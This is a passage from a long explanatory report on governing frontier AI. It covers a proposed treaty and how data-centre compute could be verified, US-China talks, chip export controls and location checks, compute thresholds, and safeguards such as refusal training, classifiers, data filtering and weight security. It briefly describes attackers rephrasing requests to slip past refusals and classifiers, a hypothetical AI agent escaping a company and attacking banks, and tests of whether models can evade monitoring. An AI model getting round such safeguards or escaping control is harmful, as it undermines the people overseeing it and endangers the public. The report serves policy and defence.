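Limits on compute alone would not work for long, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A single invention can also bring sudden progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth around two years of progress, and a new approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances frontier AI or makes cheating easier to hide. Self-driving cars and other safe, narrow uses would be exempt.

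Inspectors would look for forbidden research by interviewing researchers and examining the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to do the forbidden work. The permitted runs could use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm in one of them would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

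The research rules are the weakest part of the plan. The chip rules resemble nuclear safeguards, since both track objects, but the research rules are closer to the Biological Weapons Convention because inspectors would have to judge what somebody is trying to discover. A new training method can fit on a page, and a researcher can work it out alone. The draft cites governments' experience in restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research, but most of that research took place in state laboratories or under military secrecy. AI researchers publish openly, change employers often and work mainly for companies that sell the results.

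### Enforcement and costs

Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would come first, aimed mostly at countries outside the treaty. If a country or group were caught working towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That wording leaves room for sabotage and, at the extreme, military attack. The draft's enforcement provisions are at least stronger than those of many treaties, and enforcement was the only design feature that Hoffman's team linked to better results in treaties outside trade and finance. How enforcement would work if the United States or China broke the treaty is less clear. Neither could realistically punish the other, so the main penalty would be that the other country starts racing again.

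Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the research ban is controversial and would have to be fairly broad within AI. They also say the treaty needs unprecedented cooperation, which governments do not yet have the will for. Because existing chips would survive, a country that broke out of the treaty might build superintelligence quickly. Scrapping the chips and chip factories could make this take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. The draft also assumes that AI progress will continue to need a lot of compute.

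The plan mainly controls training. Under the plan, governments would also have to control the use of AI if existing models could do much of the work of AI research. AI is already getting closer to that point, since leading laboratories now have it write most of their code. If models take over more of the research as well, a ban on large training runs would leave the most useful research tool in place, and inspectors would have to monitor how people use it.

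Many people who accept the danger would still prefer a shorter pause, in which AI systems help researchers solve the safety problems within a few years. Scher and colleagues grant that this might work if a sufficiently cautious developer tried it, but they reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problems and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with the job. That is reasonable, but it makes a halt of several decades depend on a judgement that experts widely disagree about. A government that thought the problems could be solved in five years would have little reason to agree to a thirty-year halt. The draft partly addresses this with a staged version, which begins with measures to build confidence and adds restrictions as governments become willing.

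### Can inspectors check what a data centre is doing?

A promise has to be specific before anyone can verify it. Nobody can check "we will not build dangerous AI", but inspectors might be able to check that no job at a certain data centre used more than 10²⁴ operations in March. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western authors, examines how to turn general goals into claims that can be checked. It discusses three approaches that governments could combine: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and interviews fit fairly naturally under oversight. Proof covers evidence about a computation that outsiders can test without seeing all of it, and infrastructure covers monitoring equipment in chips and data centres.

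*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares how well governments could verify several kinds of agreement. It finds that they could already verify a project with pooled resources, as well as the sharing of chips or safety knowledge if the sender can tolerate some risk of misuse. They could not yet verify detailed rules about the computations inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious work. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the report rates the prospects for verification as "very limited" now and only "limited" after those five years.

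The Oxford researchers deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers can train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve fast, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty would cover even that work. These assumptions explain most of the apparent disagreement with MIRI, which considers verification practical now. MIRI's inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant controls for them. The Oxford methods are for governments that would refuse to let foreigners into a data centre used by their own intelligence services, as most governments probably would.

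Counting chips is the simplest check. Manufacturers report each chip they make, owners declare where it is, and inspectors visit to compare serial numbers with the records. This works like plutonium accounting, but it can be exact because chips come in whole units. Chips already in circulation are harder to count, because companies bought very large numbers of AI chips before anyone kept an international register, and smugglers moved some of them. Voluntary declarations would not solve this, since each government would suspect the other of not declaring all its chips.

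A count shows how much computing a site can do, but not what it does. A confidential check of the work itself could go roughly like this:

1. The operator records each job in a log and gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if the operator changed the log.
2. Simple monitoring devices on the cables between chips record fingerprints of the data that passes, so that the operator cannot invent a log for work that never happened.
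3. The inspectors pick segments of the log at random, after the operator has committed to it.
4. A separate data centre, which both countries have examined down to the hardware, runs those segments again and compares the results.
5. The inspectors learn only whether the results match and whether the job obeyed the rules.

The special monitoring hardware and the jointly verified data centre are the two main parts of a scheme that Harack and colleagues think governments could build within a few years. Sampling makes it affordable. If a fraction *f* of the log is false, an inspector who reruns *n* segments finds at least one false segment with this probability:

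1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the log is false, inspectors who check 300 segments have a 95% chance of catching the cheat. But in a very large data centre, even 1% of the log can hide a lot of work. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations over three months would take up only about 0.32% of the log. Inspectors would need to check around 940 segments for the same chance of catching it, which is still manageable.

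The engineering is harder than the statistics. Two runs of the same job can give slightly different results even when nobody cheats, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. Inspectors would have to accept small differences without accepting any large enough to conceal cheating. Each country would also worry that the other had put a back door in the monitoring devices, which is one reason to keep the devices simple.

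### Finding hidden sites

None of this helps with chips that a country never declared. Proving that a computation took place is much easier than proving that no others took place elsewhere. To find undeclared work, governments would rely on intelligence and whistleblowers.

Satellites can find large data centres from their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A site with 100,000 H100s needs well over 100 megawatts. The 320 chips in the earlier example need only about half a megawatt, no more than a small factory, so satellites would not pick them out, though purchase records and intercepted messages might. Harack and colleagues think such methods can show the broad shape of a country's AI activity but cannot reliably reveal what its computers are doing. Intelligence can also be wrong, as it was in 2003, when the United States went to war partly over Iraqi weapons programmes that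 turned out not to exist.

Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites miss, and a large AI project needs many skilled people, any of whom might talk. But they may come forward too late. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, had a huge staff, yet it ran for about fifteen years before a defector exposed it, and an AI project could finish in months. Rewards, safe routes out and regular private interviews might lead to earlier disclosures, but they would work least well in the countries where informants have most to fear.

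Each method also exposes something that a government or company would rather keep to itself.

| Method | Usable now? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts at declared sites | Yes, once owners declare them | The location and size of data centres, including military ones |
| Inspectors with continuing access to chips | Yes, if governments let them in | Possibly model weights, company methods and secret government work |
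| Reruns of logged work | No, it needs new hardware and a jointly verified data centre | Very little if the equipment is sound, a great deal if it has a back door |
| Satellites, power use and purchase records | Yes | The watching country's sources, if it has to show its evidence |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes, with large differences between countries | Research ideas and trade secrets |

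### What carries over from nuclear inspections

Many of the IAEA's routine methods would work for AI. Data centres could file declarations and building plans, inspectors could check these against what they find on site, and cameras and seals could show whether anyone had moved the chips. The agency's practice of comparing a state's reports with measurements and public records would transfer best, because AI projects leave many records, including electricity contracts, chip orders and job advertisements.

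Environmental sampling has no good equivalent for AI. A laboratory can determine how far uranium was enriched from a speck on a cloth, even after the equipment has gone. A computation leaves only heat and a power bill, which inspectors can use to estimate roughly how much computing took place but not its purpose. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can also copy the weights to another country in hours. A broken seal on stored plutonium is a useful warning because a thief still has to turn the material into a bomb. A similar warning is much less useful for AI because a stolen or newly trained model is already ready to use.

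The IAEA also addresses a different political problem, because its inspections do not limit the recognised nuclear powers, whereas an AI treaty would have to bind the United States and China above all. The agreements between Washington and Moscow are a better model for that. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah for 13 years, and each group checked what left the plant. Resident inspectors at data centres would be more intrusive, because a missile plant makes one kind of product and a data centre may hold the secrets of thousands of customers.

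### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks countries might restrain one another without signing an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, end by bombing data centres. Each country knows this, so none tries to build such an AI. The paper proposes making this arrangement more stable by stating clearly what would provoke each response and by building data centres away from cities. It also calls for tighter control of chips and model weights to keep them from terrorists.

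Deterrence is attractive because it needs no inspectors and no trust. A country would act only in its own interest, which it would presumably do anyway. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas nobody knows what the last step before a dominant AI would look like, and rivals would have to spot it inside a private company's computers. Acting too late would be useless, so a nervous government would have reason to attack early, perhaps over a false alarm. And if developers can train models across many sites, as the Oxford report assumes, a few bombs would not stop them.

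Sabotage also tends to delay a programme without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on to enrich far more uranium. Attacks can also leave inspectors knowing less about a programme. After the bombing in June 2025, they lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

Deterrence and MIRI's treaty both depend on watching rivals closely, and both ultimately rely on a threat to wreck a project that goes too far. The treaty adds an agreed limit, inspectors who can say whether anyone has crossed it, and a way for a country to prove that it has complied. Those additions matter a great deal in a crisis, when a government has to decide whether a rival's new data centre justifies an attack.

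### What governments have agreed so far

The pace of AI development has become a public issue, as the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 shows. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that his company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and that outsiders usually guessed too high. This is a problem for deterrence as well as treaties. If outsiders misjudge how much computation is used to train commercial models in a fairly open country, a rival government would find it even harder to judge a secret project.

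American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They met again in September 2026, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls that meeting the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade negotiations. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, and cites mutual mistrust as a major obstacle. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments confirmed they would hold further talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

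The two announcements are nearly identical in substance but use different names for the technology. The White House said the countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text says "AI" throughout, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which compares the two. A bigger gap is that it is unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel and what each government would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

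An incident channel between the American and Chinese governments could still prevent a disaster. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese banks, a quick explanation might persuade China that the United States had not ordered the attack. The channel would cost little and expose few secrets, but it would work only if both sides answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The episode supports the argument by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, that the two governments need to get used to talking before an emergency.

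The governments also discussed exchanging testing practices. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the next meeting to cover methods for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Common tests would help later agreements, because a limit on dangerous abilities means little if each country measures them differently. However, some tests are risky to share. For example, a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains hints about how to make one.

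The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent named a military promise among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is broader than a similar statement by Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which was about the use of nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives a vaguer account, in which Xi calls for coordination on security risks and for AI to always remain under human control.

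If the promise is as Bessent describes it, it is welcome but almost impossible to check. According to the Oxford report, military AI is the area with the least hope of verification, and "involved" could mean anything from a general weighing the evidence to an officer pressing a button when prompted. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

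Changes in the chip trade are making a treaty harder. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chips and export controls among the big disputes that remain. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy while it tries to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. An international chip register would be easiest to run while a handful of firms supply everyone. If China succeeds, one of the two countries that most need monitoring will have a complete and separate supply chain.

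Britain wants a wider agreement on principles. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his office describes in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain will seek support for it while chairing the G20 in 2027, which is an advantage because the group includes both the United States and China. Both countries signed Britain's Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025. Trump's objection to global rules makes a compact with penalties unlikely, and one without them would resemble the treaties for which Hoffman's team could find no measurable benefit. The most useful part may be the disclosure of incidents, since the American and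 Chinese governments have already accepted the idea and still have to decide what counts as an incident.

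## What safeguards can be built into chips and AI models?

Governments and companies can build safeguards into chips and AI models without waiting for a treaty. For chips, the main safeguard today is control over who may buy them. Chips could eventually also report their location and what they are computing, but only simple location checks are in use so far. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, screen users' requests and the models' answers, leave dangerous material out of the training data, and guard the weights against theft. Most of these safeguards stop working once anyone can download the weights, except for filtering the training data, which gives only partial protection.

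### Why advanced chips are a chokepoint

The supply chain from ASML through TSMC to Nvidia is very narrow. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and nearly all of it comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A country that wants an independent supply has to replace all of these companies, and being good at one step doesn't help much if another is missing.

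### How export controls work

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Companies need a licence to export any chip above a certain performance. The United States also claims authority over chips that foreign companies make with American technology. Almost every advanced factory uses some, so a Taiwanese manufacturer has to follow American rules even when its customer is Chinese. Nvidia responded to the early limits by designing slower chips for the Chinese market, and the government then tightened the limits. The government now allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China case by case, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

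Some restricted chips reach China anyway. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have done so (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Until recently, Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in other countries, which was much simpler than smuggling them.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing controls on renting chips into line with those on shipping them. Exporters also need licences to send advanced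 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government sees a risk of diversion, though many sales to American-owned companies are exempt. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared.

Congress may go further. The House's final version of the annual defence bill includes three bills, and lawmakers expect to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where their chips are, and the Match Act covers chipmaking equipment. The outcome could still change, since Nvidia and the White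 House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill in 2025. China objects to all three bills and has warned about the damage to trade (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### What scarcity has done to China

The research group Epoch AI has compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, with the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye (2026) bought satellite images for *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* and identified the cooling units on the roofs. They used the size and number of these units to estimate how much heat the buildings can shed, and from that how much power the computers can draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably inside.

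Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together they have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, and only two of the other Chinese sites that the researchers examined are likely to match Horinger today. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

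Cottier and Bye blame export controls for Huawei's lag behind Nvidia, and they are probably mostly right. China has plenty of electricity, and the authorities demolished villages to make room for the campus, so neither power nor land seems to be the main constraint. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, find that Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, that each chip performs worse, and that the controls limit its ability to improve either. Memory is the tightest constraint for now. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

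Still, China's chip industry was behind before the controls began, and nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without them. A comparison of two sites is also weak evidence about two countries. If SemiAnalysis is right, the restricted Nvidia chips in China draw more than five times the power that Horinger's AI buildings can supply. American policy could also close the gap. Selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

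Scarcity also does less to prevent any single training run than the 7% figure suggests. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, Horinger's chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days, compared with less than three for Colossus 2. The Chinese site could therefore train a very large model, but its owner would have much less computing power left for experiments and serving customers. This fits the estimate in MIRI's draft treaty that the leading Chinese company was only about six months behind. Export controls have made Chinese AI smaller and probably slower, but they haven't kept China out of advanced AI.

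### How a chip could prove where it is

Export controls would be easier to enforce if officials could tell where a chip went after its sale. The Chip Security Act offers several ways to do this. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chip itself, known as pings. A secure ping could work like this:

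1. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key inside each chip and keeps a record of it.
2. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back at once.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so:

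maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 kilometres

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres. A chip on Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away and would need at least about 20 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so they can't make a chip look closer to the server than it is.

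A smuggler's better options are to extract the chip's key and put it in a device near the server, or never to connect the chip. Extracting the key is difficult if the manufacturer has protected it well. Keeping the chip offline is easy, and officials would need to decide how to treat a chip that doesn't report, because it may instead be broken, in storage or on a military network. They could send an inspector, which costs money, or require chips to stop working when they fail to report, which customers would strongly oppose.

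Nvidia already uses part of this method. On 30 November 2026 it began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its location software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The system, called Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips and combines signal delays with data from the servers. Nvidia had launched it a year earlier so customers could monitor their own equipment. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that the company would not say at the time whether the system could prevent smuggling.

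The chip industry has given two different accounts of whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia's new requirement makes Foster's account more believable. It doesn't show that location checks can defeat a professional smuggler, since companies that agree to install the software are presumably not the ones planning to move their chips. Still, smuggling is a big enough problem to make the effort worthwhile. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes it as large-scale and as undermining the controls.

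### Other controls in hardware

A chip's location is the easiest thing to check because it doesn't depend on what the chip is doing. Engineers have proposed several controls that would reveal more than location or restrict the chip's use.

| Control | What it would do | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Let two parties run agreed code on secret data and see only the result | Available in the newest chips | A powerful state might break it |
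| Tamper-detecting meters for power and data traffic | Show how hard chips are working and how much they communicate | Engineers could add them to existing data centres | They can't identify the computation |
| Expiring licences | Slow or stop a chip until its owner gets a new digital permit | Proposed | Whoever issues permits holds an off switch |
| Limits on connections | Stop chips from joining large clusters | Proposed | Developers may learn to train with slower links |
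| Checks inside the processor | Prove that a computation followed the rules, or block it | Needs a new generation of chips | Old chips stay in use for years |

Experts disagree widely about the most ambitious of these safeguards, hardware checks good enough for rival states. At a roundtable that the UN Scientific Advisory Board held for its brief, optimists thought such checks would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists thought them impossible. The board expects sophisticated checks on chips to take a few years to develop and spread to enough of the world's computing power, so verification would have to start with simpler methods such as company reports and tamper-resistant logs.

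A control that the seller can operate remotely is also a security risk for the buyer. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a back door, which Nvidia denied. A chip that the American government could switch off would be harder to sell in any country that worries about a future dispute with Washington, and the switch would be an attractive target for hackers. Location checks avoid much of this problem because they report where a chip is and let people decide how to respond.

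### Why compute thresholds age

Legislators need some way to decide which models a rule covers, and many have chosen training compute. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts, and the amount is easier to measure than danger. Unfortunately, better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then:

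years until a lower amount is enough = log(compute needed today ÷ lower amount) ÷ log(*g*)

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take only 10²⁴ in about 2.6 years (log(100) ÷ log(6)), or in 4.2 years at the threefold rate that MIRI uses. The number of chips needed falls in proportion, from about 32,000 H100s for a three-month run of 10²⁶ operations to 320 for a run of 10²⁴, which is few enough to escape notice by satellite.

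Whether a threshold should fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models might reasonably rise as companies train larger ones, but one meant to cover models that can help someone make a weapon has to fall, because training a model with that ability takes less computing power every year. Many laws use a single threshold for both purposes.

### The line at 10²⁶ operations

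The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's and New York's main frontier AI laws use the same threshold, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The bill would require companies that train frontier models and meet certain size criteria to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, among other duties.

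Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below that line, many of them far below it. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run crossing the line.

The bill and the company appear to count the same compute. The bill includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure also includes training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The two counts may still differ when a large model writes training data for a smaller one, because the bill doesn't mention the compute that this uses. A developer could run many experiments and generate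 a great deal of data without bringing the final model any closer to the bill's threshold.

So the threshold would miss many models that its drafters presumably wanted to cover, though it might not miss Anthropic's strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the same post, points out that the company said "most", so its Mythos and Fable models may have used more. The other models would still not be covered, because the bill's duties apply to each frontier model, and a model below the threshold is not one even if its developer has trained larger models.

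The bill also makes this hard to correct. The official in charge would have to review the threshold at least every two years and take account of more efficient algorithms, but could only raise it. That is odd, because efficiency is the best argument for lowering it. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that change would offset about 15 months of improvement.

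The bill's tests of company size may stay useful longer than its compute threshold, because research spending is harder to reduce than the compute used in one training run. The bill defines a large frontier developer as one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company that spends that much on AI is worth watching whatever its latest model cost to train. But these tests apply only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. Dropping that condition would fix much of the problem, though the tests would still miss a small group that copies a large company's methods.

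Another option is to measure the model instead of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, which now supplies much of a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, such as whether it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

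Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities is a better way to assess danger than counting the operations used to train it, but a test can only reveal an ability after the model has it. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out the total before training.

A treaty would face the same difficulty. backslashN argues that Anthropic's figures are bad news for plans that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another reader concludes that secret projects would be easier than expected, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. MIRI's proposed ceiling is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, which gives it a margin of a few years.

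### Training models to refuse

The most familiar safeguard in a model is its refusal to answer dangerous requests. Developers write or generate many requests, some dangerous and some that only resemble dangerous ones, and train the model to refuse the first group and answer the second. The second group is necessary because a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse anything that mentions a virus. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) also teaches the model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about the policy before answering. This helps with unusual requests because the model can apply a rule as well as imitate examples.

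Refusal training is cheap and works well on ordinary users, including most people who ask for something dangerous on impulse. But it teaches the model to withhold dangerous knowledge without removing that knowledge, and people keep finding ways to phrase requests so that the model fails to recognise them as dangerous. It provides very little protection once the model's weights are public.

### Screening requests and answers

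Developers can add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that check conversations for danger. One classifier reads the user's request and can block it before it reaches the main model. Another reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. The second can catch dangerous answers to requests that looked harmless.

Anthropic tested classifiers as a safeguard in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers listed permitted and forbidden subjects, had a model generate examples of each in many styles and languages, and trained classifiers on the results. In a test of 10,000 artificial attempts to get round the safeguards, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing required rose by 23.7%. A later version, *Constitutional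 Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), starts with checks that need little computing and sends only suspicious conversations to more intensive ones. It refuses about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

Even that rate produces a lot of false alarms. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, and 100 come from people seriously trying to make a weapon. A rate of 0.05% would block about 50,000 innocent requests. Even if the classifiers also caught all 100 dangerous ones, only about one blocked request in 500 would be a real threat. A company can reasonably decline to answer on that evidence, but it would be a mistake to close the account or call the police. The company first needs to review the user's other conversations, which takes staff time and intrudes on users' privacy.

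Attackers sometimes get past classifiers, but a serious project needs many correct answers, and each attempt gives the company another chance to notice. Classifiers therefore work best when the company can connect one user's requests over time, which is harder if the user has several accounts or splits the work between different companies' models.

None of this applies to open-weight models. The classifier is a separate program on the developer's servers, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

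### Leaving dangerous material out of training

In theory, a model can't reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion fragments of text. Some were trained on unfiltered text, while for others the team first removed documents that might help with biological weapons. A quick search for specialist terms flagged suspicious documents, which a classifier then examined more closely. The filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute.

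The filtered models did far worse on questions about dangerous biology, scoring close to chance, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They then trained the filtered models on the missing material, as an attacker might. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million fragments of text about biological threats. That was over ten times as much as models withstood when developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

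This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive the release of a model's weights, but the protection has limits. The attackers' 300 million fragments amounted to about a 1,800th of the original training text, so a well-funded group could afford to go much further. It would first need to find the right documents, which takes some expertise, but scientists have published many of them. The experiment shows that a developer can keep a model from readily teaching dangerous material from its own knowledge, but the filtered models could still use such information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.

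The models were also small. A much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, which no developer is going to remove, so the result may not hold at 100 times the size. In dual-use subjects, filtering also removes documents that vaccine researchers could use. A company that keeps its weights private can offer a second, unfiltered model to researchers whose identity it has checked, but the publisher of an open model has to choose one version for everybody.

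### Protecting the weights from theft

Refusals and classifiers can prevent misuse of a private model only while its weights are secure, because a thief can run the model without them, just as someone who downloads an open model can. Some developers publish their weights and have arguments for doing so, but theft gives the model to one party, probably a hostile one, and the developer may not notice.

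*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the RAND Corporation, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing an employee, exploiting software flaws and planting equipment in a data centre. It defines five levels of security by the attacker each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority. It concluded that no company could reach the highest level soon without help from governments. Its fairly conventional advice is to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and prepare for dishonest employees. It also recommends confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted even while a chip is using them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that hardware for verification would overlap a good deal with hardware for protecting models, so money spent on one also helps the other.

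Model weights are large, so limiting outgoing traffic can slow their theft. Copying out a terabyte of weights would take about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Capping outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second would stretch that to more than nine days, and someone might notice in that time. But a popular model can need a higher cap to send answers to its users. A service that writes a million fragments of text a second sends out about 4 megabytes a second, and a thief who could hide the weights in all of that traffic would need about three days. Companies can reduce the risk by splitting the service into many small parts with separate limits.

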